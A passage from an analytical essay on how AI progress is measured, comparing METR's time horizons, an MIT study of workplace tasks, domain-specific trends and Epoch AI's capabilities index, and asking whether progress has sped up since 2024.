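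These problems are worse at higher success rates. At a slope of 0.6, the formula makes the 99% horizon about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon, but METR doesn't think its data can support such a figure. METR would need about 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths, almost all free of errors. If 2% of the tasks at each length were impossible because of design mistakes, even a perfect system would score only 98% at every length, and its 99% horizon would be zero.

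### A much flatter curve for workplace tasks

The slope can also be far from 0.6. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT FutureTech, tested 41 language models on 6,648 tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in their jobs. The study included only tasks for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%. GPT-5 turned these tasks into specific, self-contained assignments of about 150 words, and each model answered in at most 700 words.

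People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. They also said how long each assignment would take a person. Mertens and colleagues counted a rating of 7 or more as success, which meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits. By this standard, the models succeeded 60% of the time.

Longer tasks were only slightly harder. The log-odds of success fell by 0.27 for every tenfold increase in length, or 0.081 per doubling. At that rate, a model that succeeded on 60% of tasks of one length would succeed on about 53% of tasks ten times as long. For the leading models alone, the log-odds fell slightly faster, by 0.308 per tenfold increase, or 0.093 per doubling.

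Here are two imaginary systems that both have a one-hour horizon:

| Length of task | Success at slope 0.6 | Success at slope 0.093 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 97% | 63% |
| 15 minutes | 77% | 55% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 23% | 45% |
| 16 hours | 8% | 41% |

The slope affects what people would notice as AI improves. If both horizons grew from 15 minutes to four hours, success on one-hour tasks would rise from 23% to 77% at the steep slope, but only from 45% to 55% at the flat one. Mertens and colleagues call the first pattern a crashing wave, because success rises quickly at one task length after another. They call the second a rising tide, because success rises a little at every length. Their data fit the rising tide. Models from 2025 outperformed those from 2023 and 2024 by about the same amount, in log-odds, on short and long tasks. Larger models also outperformed smaller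 ones, but their advantage shrank as the tasks got longer.

Mertens and colleagues considered several explanations for why success falls more steeply with task length in METR's data than in their own. When they fitted a single curve to METR's data, the log-odds of success fell by 1.08 per tenfold increase in task length, four times as steeply as in their data. This is still flatter than METR's average of 0.6 per doubling, or 2.0 per tenfold increase, probably because combining models with very different horizons flattens the curve. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks changed the slope only from 1.08 to 0.99, so the absence of such tasks from O\*NET explains little of the difference.

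Errors in the reported times could also flatten the curve, since they mix short tasks with long ones. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5, which they consider implausible. But errors that large do happen. Kwa and colleagues compared time estimates for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, with the times their contractors took. Four problems in the category "under 15 minutes", which Kwa and colleagues had counted as 3.9 minutes each, took the contractors 33 minutes on average. Four problems are little evidence, but the MIT study relies entirely on people's estimates of working time, and most people gave theirs after reading the AI's answers.

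Mertens and colleagues think the difference in tasks may be more important. Most of METR's tasks have a definite right answer that a program can check, whereas many O\*NET tasks allow a range of acceptable answers. Occupation doesn't seem to explain much, because tasks from computing and mathematical jobs had a slope of only 0.29 per tenfold increase. The format may also matter, because a project that would take someone a week has to fit into a 150-word assignment and a 700-word answer, which could remove much of what makes long projects difficult.

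### One improvement, several speeds

According to the MIT study, the leading models succeeded on about 60% of 1.5-hour tasks in the second quarter of 2024 and just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The fitted trend is a gain of 0.411 in log-odds a year at every length of task. To convert this into growth in the horizon, we divide by the slope:

doublings of the horizon per year = yearly gain in log-odds / β.

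The table keeps the gain at 0.411 and changes only the slope. It is illustrative arithmetic, since real workplace tasks don't have METR's slope.

| Slope per doubling of length | Source of the slope | Time for the horizon to double |
|---|---|---|
| 0.093 | Leading models on workplace tasks | 2.7 months |
| 0.325 | MIT's single curve for METR's data | 9.5 months |
| 0.6 | METR's average | 17.5 months |

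Mertens and colleagues report the 2.7-month doubling time in the first row, which corresponds to a rise in success of 8 to 10 percentage points a year. The doubling time is this short because the curve is flat, so a small increase in success moves the point where it crosses 60% to much longer tasks. At this pace, the length of task on which models succeed 60% of the time would grow from 1.5 hours to about 70 hours in fifteen months, while success on the original 1.5-hour tasks would rise by only about 11 points.

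The same trend can be expressed as a fall in the failure rate. If a model succeeds on a share *s* of tasks, its failure rate falls by a proportion of about 0.411 × *s* a year, so it halves in roughly 0.69/(0.411 × *s*) years. The halving time is 2.8 years when *s* is 61% and 2.2 years when it is 77%, the range Mertens and colleagues report for tasks between five minutes and 24 hours long.

The horizon can even double faster where success rises more slowly. If success means a rating of 9, better than the average worker's output, the horizon doubles in 1.6 months instead of 2.7, but the failure rate takes longer to halve, 3.2 to 4.5 years. On METR's tasks, Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, much more slowly than in the MIT study. But multiplying METR's 1.7 doublings a year by a slope of 0.6 gives a gain of about one unit of log-odds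 a year, roughly two and a half times the gain in the MIT study, though the two studies cover different periods.

Mertens and colleagues warn about this and prefer to measure progress by changes in the success rate. If the curve were completely flat, any improvement would make the horizon grow infinitely fast. Similarly, METR excludes other benchmarks from its main analysis if more than half of the models have slopes below 0.25 per doubling. By that standard, the curve for workplace tasks is much too flat for a horizon to be meaningful, and the 2.7-month figure is weak evidence of how quickly AI is taking over longer work.

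### The horizon as a transformed score

Exponential growth in the horizon and linear growth in a benchmark score can describe the same results, even when success falls steeply with task length. Suppose a benchmark's task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one second to 30 hours, a range of 16.7 doublings. If a system solved every task shorter than its horizon and none that were longer, each doubling of its horizon would add 1/16.7 of the tasks, or about 6 percentage points, to its score. Real systems fail some shorter tasks and solve some longer ones. These failures and successes roughly cancel out because the logistic curve is symmetrical, as long as the horizon isn't near either end of the range.

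| Share of tasks solved | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 40% | 1.7 minutes |
| 50% | 5.5 minutes |
| 60% | 17 minutes |
| 70% | 56 minutes |
| 80% | 3 hours |

A system that gained 10 percentage points a year would therefore have a horizon that doubled about every seven months. A graph of the left column would show steady progress and a graph of the right column would show exponential growth, although both contain the same information.

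METR's tasks aren't spread perfectly evenly, but its results are close to this pattern. The logarithm of the horizon is nearly linear in the plain share of tasks solved, and each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 6 percentage points. This is largely a consequence of the method, because when every system attempts the same tasks, the number a system solves nearly determines where its fitted curve crosses 50%. *How to game the METR plot* therefore suggests that the horizon may add little information beyond accuracy on the benchmark.

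A time horizon adds little when we compare two systems on the same set of tasks, but plain scores can't be compared between sets. If METR removed half of the very short tasks, a modern system's score would fall because it solves nearly all of them, while its horizon should change much less. Calculating a horizon also requires human completion times, and the mathematics did not guarantee that success would fall fairly regularly as tasks got longer. METR notes that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, even though the price should be a reasonable guide to the hours involved.

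### Is time the natural unit?

The case for measuring difficulty in time is that people already use time to plan and pay for work, and that zero hours means no work. Time can also put systems that no ordinary benchmark could compare on one scale, from GPT-2, with a horizon of two seconds, to OpenAI's o3, with 110 minutes. And if all the times are off by the same factor, forecasts change little. Kwa and colleagues calculated that a system would reach a one-month horizon, or 167 working hours, 4.8 years after o1 if the horizon kept doubling every 218 days. If o1's true horizon were half as long, that would delay the date by 0.6 years. A doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

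But a tenfold increase in the time a task takes people doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty for AI hardly rises across tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, but that the relationship is close to linear elsewhere. Extending a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A system that improved steadily would seem to speed up as its horizon rose from 2 to 30 minutes.

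A deeper objection is that the time people need may grow exponentially with a task's difficulty. Suppose each extra unit of difficulty doubles that time. An AI system whose ability rises by one unit a year would then have a horizon that doubles every year. Its ability would be growing linearly, and its horizon would grow exponentially only because human time does. Kwa and colleagues found that different people's times for a given task tend to vary by multiples rather than by fixed amounts, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

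If hours are treated as equal units of ability, doubling o3's horizon of 110 minutes would count as more progress than everything from GPT-2 to o3, even if the next model were only a modest upgrade. Measuring progress in doublings avoids this conclusion, but it puts the horizon back on a logarithmic scale, where it closely follows the plain score.

Hours seem the most natural unit for measuring how much labour AI can replace, but a time horizon doesn't convert directly into hours saved. METR says that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation, because people still have to write instructions, check the output and repair failures, which may become more complicated on longer tasks. For some work, automation may not be worthwhile if the success rate is below 98%. A company that wants to know how many hours it would save has to measure the time its staff would spend on instructions,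 checks and repairs, as well as the horizon.

The measurements are also weakest for the longest tasks, which matter most for measuring recent models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the collection to 228 tasks, but people had completed timed attempts at only five of the 31 that take eight hours or more, and the other times are estimates. METR now says its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Small choices in the analysis also affect long horizons more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme, lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but changed earlier ones less.

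No finite horizon corresponds to full human-level ability. A system that could do every task people can do, however long, at least half the time would have an infinite 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues point out that the horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially before such a system arrived. A straight line on a logarithmic scale therefore can't predict when that would happen. It can give a date for a finite milestone, such as their one-month target, which they chose partly based on how long new employees often need to become useful.

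## How rates differ between kinds of task

AI can lag on a task in level, meaning it performs worse than on other tasks today, or in rate, meaning it improves more slowly. Suppose AI systems have a 50% time horizon of 100 minutes on programming and 2 minutes on operating a computer with a mouse. The second horizon is 50 times shorter, or 5.6 doublings behind. If both horizons double every four months, the ratio stays at 50, and computer use reaches each milestone about 23 months after programming. If the computer-use horizon instead doubles every 20 months, then after five years programming has gone through fifteen doublings and computer use three, and the ratio has grown to about 200,000.

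A forecaster can only predict progress on the lagging task by adding a fixed delay if both tasks improve at the same rate. If the lagging task improves more slowly, a fixed delay is too optimistic, and the error grows every year.

Hardly anyone disputes that AI's level of ability differs between kinds of task, but people disagree about rates of progress. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025) cites a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu that chess programs of the early 1990s would have had time horizons of hours or days if measured on chess alone, although they could do nothing else. The conversion from Elo ratings to hours is speculative, but any plausible conversion gives an enormous difference in level.

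### METR's nine benchmarks

In July 2025, METR examined whether the growth it had found on software tasks also occurred elsewhere. It estimated how long people take to do the tasks in nine benchmarks with published scores. It then fitted the same curve relating success to task length, adjusted for guessing, since random guessing gets 25% of four-option questions right on average.

Where a benchmark reported separate scores for easy, medium and hard tasks, METR could estimate both the horizon and the slope of the curve. Many benchmarks publish only one overall percentage, which isn't enough to estimate both. For these, METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own tasks, and chose the horizon that made the curve predict the published score. When METR tested this method on its own tasks, the results were usually within 25% of the original horizons.

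The human times are rougher. Thomas Kwa, one of the researchers, timed himself on 28 competition problems from MATH. For LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, he used 8, 20 and 40 minutes for the three levels of difficulty, based on his practice for job interviews. If all these times are off by the same factor, the doubling time doesn't change. But if the hard puzzles take 80 minutes and the easy ones 8, the horizon has been growing faster than METR estimated.

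| Kind of task | 50% horizon | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics, software | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| Operating a computer | 40–100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving | Not comparable | About 20 months |

METR concluded that progress was not clearly slower than exponential in any domain it examined. This conclusion is about the shape of the trends, not their rates, since growth is exponential whether the time horizon doubles every three months or every 20. The evidence about shape is also weak, because each trend includes only the models that set a new record, and a slowdown would be hard to see in so few noisy results.

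The similar rate for computer use matters most to the dispute, but it is one of the least certain results. The computer-use benchmark OSWorld had no separate scores by difficulty, so METR had to assume a slope of 0.6. If the true slope were 1.2, the same scores would mean that OSWorld's horizon was growing half as fast. METR saw this error on LiveCodeBench, where the true slope is much steeper and assuming 0.6 made growth look too fast.

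The gap in computer use might also close abruptly instead of staying constant. In OSWorld, more than 75% of the failed attempts examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks, and a single fix could remove this weakness. METR doubts that this fully explains the gap, because systems were also far behind on WebArena, where they could read a web page's underlying structure.

For driving, METR used a website that collects reports of how far Teslas travel before the human driver takes over. It converted distance to time by assuming 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. If takeovers happen at random, on average once every *k* minutes, the chance of driving *t* minutes without one is e^(−*t*/*k*). This falls to 50% when *t* is *k* × ln 2, so the horizon is about 0.69*k*. The horizon doubled around 0.6 times a year.

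Drivers may turn the system on only where they expect it to work, which would bias this figure. METR also thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo doesn't publish the data needed to check. Driving was the only trend METR took from everyday use instead of a benchmark, so we can't tell whether it is slow because driving is a physical task, because Tesla is a single company, or because AI generally improves more slowly in everyday use than on benchmarks.

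### Tasks without a useful horizon

On some tasks, length hardly predicts difficulty, so a time horizon can't measure the rate of progress. On Video-MME, a set of questions about videos, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline, METR calculated that the model's score would drop below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes.

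METR tested whether long videos were easy merely because most of the footage was irrelevant. It ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, which records how much of each video a viewer needs to see. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by only about 0.9 percentage points, and the data were consistent with no effect. METR suspects that a longer video doesn't add steps to the answer in the way that a longer programming job does. Price likewise failed to predict success on the freelance software jobs in SWE-Lancer, and METR recommends reporting the share of the money a model earns on them instead of a horizon.

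### The argument for similar slopes

In *Straight lines on graphs*, Joel Becker argues that the rates of progress in this study are strikingly similar, given how much the levels of ability differ. Becker works at METR with the researchers who ran the study. His starting assumption is that AI's writing quality, research taste and other less measurable abilities also double every three to seven months, even where they are far less impressive today than its programming. He doesn't think this is literally true, but considers it a better first guess than the alternatives. In his experience, people who distrust such trend lines eventually notice that the lines are more accurate than their own predictions.

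Whether growth rates count as similar depends on how far ahead one is forecasting, because differences between them compound. A horizon that doubles every three months grows about 4,000-fold in three years, while one that doubles every seven months grows 35-fold. For two tasks at opposite ends of Becker's range, the ratio of the faster-growing horizon to the slower one would therefore increase more than 100-fold over that period.

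Kwa wrote in reply to Ho's essay that both the horizon and its rate of increase vary significantly between domains. But when another reader suggested that benchmarks closer to economic value would improve more slowly, Kwa predicted that they would be harder by a constant factor and improve at similar rates.

Models good at one benchmark tend to be good at others, but this doesn't show that they improve at similar rates on each. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives an average rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that every benchmark puts the models in the same order. If each new model were slightly better at driving and vastly better at mathematics, the two rankings would agree perfectly.

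Becker also suggests that rates could diverge because initial training on large amounts of text improves performance on nearly everything, while later training targets particular kinds of problem, since companies can't afford to build practice tasks for all of them. If initial training brought two doublings a year in every field and later training added a third in targeted fields, the targeted fields would be ahead by an extra factor of two after one year and 32 after five. A slow field could also speed up if companies began to target it.

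### Computer use, driving, robots and cyberattacks

By 2026, AI systems could attempt much longer computer tasks. According to Ho, the best system in May 2025 scored 42.5% on OSWorld, whose tasks took people a median of about 112 seconds. At a slope of 0.6, that implies a horizon of one to two minutes. Claude Opus 4.8's 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0 implies a horizon of about 20 minutes, if we treat every task as having the median length of 1.6 hours. That is at least a tenfold increase in little more than a year, or a doubling about every four months.

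The gap between software and computer use seems to have changed little. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, cites METR's estimate that Claude Mythos Preview could succeed on 80% of three-hour software tasks. At the usual slope, its 50% horizon would be about 15 hours, which is around 45 times the figure for computer use and within the range METR found in 2025. This fits Becker's view well, but the calculation depends heavily on the assumed slope. If the slope on OSWorld 2.0 were 0.3, the horizon there would be about 4 minutes instead of 20, and much of the apparent growth would disappear.

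METR's driving series ends in 2025. At the pace METR measured, Tesla's horizon would have grown only about 1.7-fold by November 2026. A change in where drivers use the system could hide growth that small.

Robotics includes both very fast and very poor results. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, describes an experiment at Anthropic, which he co-founded, on getting a four-legged robot to do a series of tasks. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could do none of them alone. People who used it were about twice as effective as people who didn't, but still needed 181 minutes for the whole set. In May 2026, Opus 4.7 completed all but one alone in under ten minutes. It failed to return a ball to its starting point, which people had also found difficult.

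Nobody can calculate a doubling time from this, because the first result was zero. Directing a robot that already walks is also closer to programming than most physical work is. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. In January 2026, METR put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, when the best model's software horizon was nearly five hours. Both findings show a large gap in ability, but neither shows how fast household robots are improving.

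OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares how well two successive models turn known software flaws into working cyberattacks. On ExploitBench, the score rose from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for Astra. On ExploitGym, it rose from 30.3% to 42.4%, a gain of about 0.5 in log-odds. OpenAI worried that the models had seen some of the older flaws during training, so it built a new test from flaws dating from June to August 2026. Two models are too few to give a reliable rate of progress for the field.

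### Epoch's indices for mathematics and software

Epoch AI publishes separate versions of its capabilities index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI, Astra had a general score of 166, a record 170 in mathematics and 164 in software. Claude Fable 5.1 had a lower general score, 164, but led in software with 167. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* warns that these indices can't show long-term differences between domains, which limits their use for comparing rates of progress.

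This is because Epoch AI builds each subject's index by taking every benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, keeping them fixed, and re-estimating each model's capability from its scores in that subject alone. The difficulty of a mathematics benchmark, for example, is therefore already expressed in units of general capability. If models had improved unusually fast at mathematics, they would have gone from failing those benchmarks to solving them over a short stretch of the general scale. This would appear in the general index as a steeper slope for those benchmarks, and the mathematics index would still rise at the general pace.

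The general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch AI added 34 and re-estimated the difficulties and slopes before calculating scores for the cybersecurity index. The same limit on comparing long-term rates applies to this index.

The indices can show how one company's models change relative to other companies' models. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude did better in software, and worse in mathematics, than their general scores would predict. The shortfall in mathematics may be shrinking, since the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general scores. The overall pattern fits Becker's suggestion that companies can make extra progress in fields they choose, although different training data could also produce it.

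### Research tasks inside OpenAI

Benchmarks may also give a misleading picture of progress in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported results for tasks that the company's researchers delegated to AI agents between January and July. An AI agent used as a classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long each would have taken a person.

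Naam calculated from these results that the models had an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes when working without human help. On tasks under 15 minutes, they succeeded alone only 86% of the time. July's results were similar to the average for the whole period, so in his view the models' performance on real research had stayed roughly flat while benchmark scores kept rising.

OpenAI reports that success rates generally rose over those months at several levels of difficulty. The two accounts may be compatible, because OpenAI seems to include successes where a researcher stepped in, while Naam counted only unaided ones. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

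Comparing July with the average is a fairly insensitive test of growth. If the horizon had doubled every four months, July's horizon would have been one and a half doublings above January's, but only about 1.7 times the horizon at the middle of the period. The expected difference would be even smaller if the average gives more weight to later months, when researchers used agents more. OpenAI also describes researchers delegating higher-level work over time. If the tasks within each length group became harder, a constant success rate would hide an improvement in the models.

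Newer data weaken the claim that progress was flat but still suggest that it was slow. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures that OpenAI released in November 2026 with a revised method. He puts the unaided 80% horizon at nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, with the OpenAI figure adjusted for unclear requests and faulty tools. OpenAI's horizon grew from June to October, but much more slowly than expected from extrapolating METR's trend.

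Horizons inferred from benchmarks were 33 times longer than the one at OpenAI, partly because METR timed contractors instead of experts who know the project. Naam estimates that this accounts for a factor of up to ten, which would leave about a threefold gap. The choice of whom to time shouldn't make the gap widen, so a lasting difference in growth would be better evidence for Naam than the factor of 33. So far he has only a few months of data from one company, and he compares them with projected benchmark horizons instead of measured ones.

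Even if the lag is real, it might not last. The Noahpinion post *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes Dwarkesh Patel's argument that AI research resembles mathematics, where models improved very suddenly. Patel thinks both fields contain many easy gains for a system persistent enough to look for them.

### Automatic checking and the choice of benchmarks

The main reason to expect different rates is that some tasks are much easier to check than others. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever led to success. A program can check a numerical answer or test a piece of code in seconds, but it may take months to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice. Naam therefore expects AI to far exceed people in chess, formal mathematics and parts of programming, where computers can generate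 unlimited practice and mark it almost perfectly, but not in judgement.

Benchmark developers also prefer tasks that a program can grade. METR points out that any such task can also be used for training, so it is hard to build a test from them without overestimating performance on real work. Becker has the same worry about his own straight-line trends. He suspects that the tasks used for measurement have become more like those used for training, in which case the progress would be real but confined to a narrowing range of work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's similar caution that Anthropic's internal capability index, which covers easily checked tasks, may overstate improvement.

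Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists several other differences between real work and benchmarks that METR itself acknowledges. METR's original tasks involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with, they rarely require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes in them seldom have severe consequences. These differences affect the level of performance, but they affect the rate of progress only if models are improving more slowly at handling them.

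The choice of tasks can also make rates look alike. METR says that, like most benchmark developers, it mainly builds tasks that models can't yet do but may manage in one or two years. If the typical task in each of two fields is five doublings beyond the current horizon, models would reach it in 20 months in a field where the horizon doubles every four months, but would take more than eight years in one where it doubles every 20 months. A developer who follows METR's practice would choose the first field and leave out the second, so a collection of benchmarks would contain mostly fast trends even if slow ones were common.

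Rates of progress also vary among tests marked by people. In GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, experienced professionals compare an AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. Margondai and colleagues report that the best 2025 model did at least as well as the expert in just under half of the comparisons, about three times the rate of the previous year's models. A rise from 16% to 48%, for example, would be a gain of about 1.6 in log-odds, more than the roughly one unit a year on METR's software tasks. The MIT study of workplace tasks also used human judges but found a gain of only 0.41 a year. Both tests used clearly specified assignments, so neither measures how fast AI is improving at work where someone first has to decide what to do.

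Automatic checking doesn't guarantee fast progress either. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model in the shortest time, and have cut it from 45 minutes to under two. Entries are easy to check by timing them, but the easy ideas have already been used. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on an already excellent entry. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, and their apparent gains turned out to be noise. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 improved it by about 1% and 1.5%. People spend roughly $2,500 on each 1% improvement.

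### What would separate the two views

80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* calls the gap between clean and messy work one of the biggest unresolved questions in forecasting human-level AI. One year of data can't settle it because the measurement errors are too large. METR's time horizon estimates have typically been uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, and its 95% range for Claude Opus 4.5 was 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. If one horizon doubles every four months and another every seven, the ratio between them takes about a year and a half to grow fourfold, which is enough to stand out from a factor-of-two error in each.

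Researchers could avoid some of that wait by running older models on new tasks. METR recently began testing more of the work that programs can't easily mark. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tasks include designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models scored arguments less well than people did. These results show a lower level of performance, but testing several generations of models on the same arguments would also show the rate of progress. The number of useful evaluations can't show a rate while it remains at zero, so the judges would need a finer scale.

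Researchers also need results on individual tasks within each kind of task, so that they can estimate its slope instead of assuming 0.6. These results are most urgent for computer use, the clearest example of a field that is far behind but apparently improving just as fast. For driving, Waymo would have to publish intervention data comparable with Tesla's.

OpenAI could test Naam's claim by saving a sample of research requests from January, with their files and instructions, and giving it to each later model. Experts could mark the results without knowing which model did the work. If unaided success rose on this fixed sample while the monthly figures stayed flat, that would mean researchers were delegating harder tasks. If both stayed flat while benchmark scores rose, the rates would really differ.

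One could test the training explanation by tracking progress in several neglected fields before and after a company builds practice tasks for some of them. If progress speeds up only in the fields with practice tasks, targeted training is causing at least part of the divergence. If it speeds up as much in the others, the gains are spreading, consistent with Becker's starting assumption.

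## Whether progress has sped up since 2024

A forecaster who wants a single trend for AI in 2026 can use one of two broad measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks, or METR's time horizon, which covers a large set of software tasks. Both seem to have started rising faster in 2024, around the time the first reasoning models came out. A forecast depends heavily on whether it extends the old rate or the new one, and on whether the change came from the models or from the tests.

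### How Epoch AI builds its index

Most benchmarks saturate within a few years, so a single benchmark rarely covers both GPT-4 and the models of 2026. The ECI combines many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the method, which fits the formula score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)) to many models and benchmarks at once. None of the capabilities (*C*), difficulties (*D*) or slopes (α) is known in advance, so a computer searches for the values that come closest to reproducing all the scores.

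The models that took more than one benchmark provide the links. Suppose four models, from oldest to newest, have these scores:

| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 27% | – |
| B | 73% | 5% |
| C | 88% | 27% |
| D | – | 88% |

We can set the old benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. A model's capability is then the log-odds of its score on that benchmark, which is −1 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. On the new benchmark, the log-odds are −3 for B and −1 for C. One extra unit of capability adds two units of log-odds, so the new benchmark's slope is 2. C would need another half unit of capability to score 50%, so the new benchmark's difficulty is 2.5. D's score of 88% is a log-odds of 2, so its capability is one unit above that difficulty, at 3.5. D is therefore 4.5 units ahead of A, although they have no benchmark in common.

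Real scores never fit the formula exactly, so the computer minimises the total squared error, with a small penalty on extreme values. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Estimates for the hardest benchmarks are the least certain, because few models have done well on them. The calculation uses no dates, so it doesn't force capability to rise in a straight line over time.

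The published ECI uses a more convenient scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. One unit on the original scale is worth about 24 ECI points. Epoch AI's figures for some of the leading models, which can change slightly when it refits the index, are:

| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142 |
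| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 |

Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 15 points a year from April 2024 to December 2025, about 90% faster than before. That implies an earlier pace of about 8 points a year. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimates a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024, so the best score seems to have risen steadily since the speed-up.

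A straight line on the ECI corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared the two measures for models that had both and found

horizon in minutes ≈ e^(3.69*C* − 4.58),

with *C* in the original units. The formula explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. A single line through the best models up to late 2025 rises by 0.55 units a year, which multiplies the horizon by 7.6 and doubles it about every four months.

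### METR's doubling times

The doubling time of METR's horizon depends on the year in which the trend line starts. METR gave these figures in January 2026, when it expanded its collection of tasks:

| Start of the trend | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, expanded tasks | Yearly growth, expanded tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
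| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The doubling times get shorter down each column, a pattern that either continued acceleration or a single speed-up would produce. If the horizon doubled every 200 days until the end of 2023 and every 90 days afterwards, a line fitted to data from 2019 onwards would mostly reflect the slow years, a line from 2023 a mixture, and a line from 2024 only the fast years.

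The change of tasks also made recent growth look faster. METR's estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty, but considers the expanded collection better overall. On the expanded tasks, the 95% range for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, just below the old estimate of 165. The expanded series has only 11 record-setting models, so the estimate that starts in 2024 depends on very few results.

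The mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had also exaggerated growth. METR (2026) explains that the regularization penalty made every model's curve slightly too flat. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length and overstates the model's horizon, while a weak model's horizon is understated. The correction lengthens the doubling time by only a few days, because even the largest reduction in a horizon, 20%, is a third of a doubling, and horizons have doubled seven or eight times since the start of 2024.

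Other choices in the analysis could matter more. METR recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model in March 2026, in several ways:

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Published method | 12 hours |
| Treat all tasks under 15 minutes as solved | 9 hours |
| Leave out tasks available to the public | 7.2 hours |
| Use other reasonable curves | Down to about 8 hours |
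| Count no task as longer than 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours |
| Adjust for errors in task lengths | About 8 hours, very uncertain |

Every alternative lowers the horizon. The adjustment in the last row is needed because METR has often overestimated the length of the tasks that seem longest. In the second row, oddly, giving the model credit for more tasks shortens its horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, and the published method accounts for those failures by flattening the whole curve.

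Even a large correction to the estimate for Opus 4.6 would leave the doubling time well below the seven months of the long-run trend. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes at the start of 2024. Reaching 12 hours by February 2026 takes about 7.5 doublings, or one every 3.3 months. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 were only 6 hours, it would take 6.5 doublings, or one every 3.8 months.

Comparing one model with the next is much less reliable. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that Opus 4.6's horizon was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. But METR's range for Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours, so Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration over those months could be a statistical artefact.

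### Horizons above 16 hours

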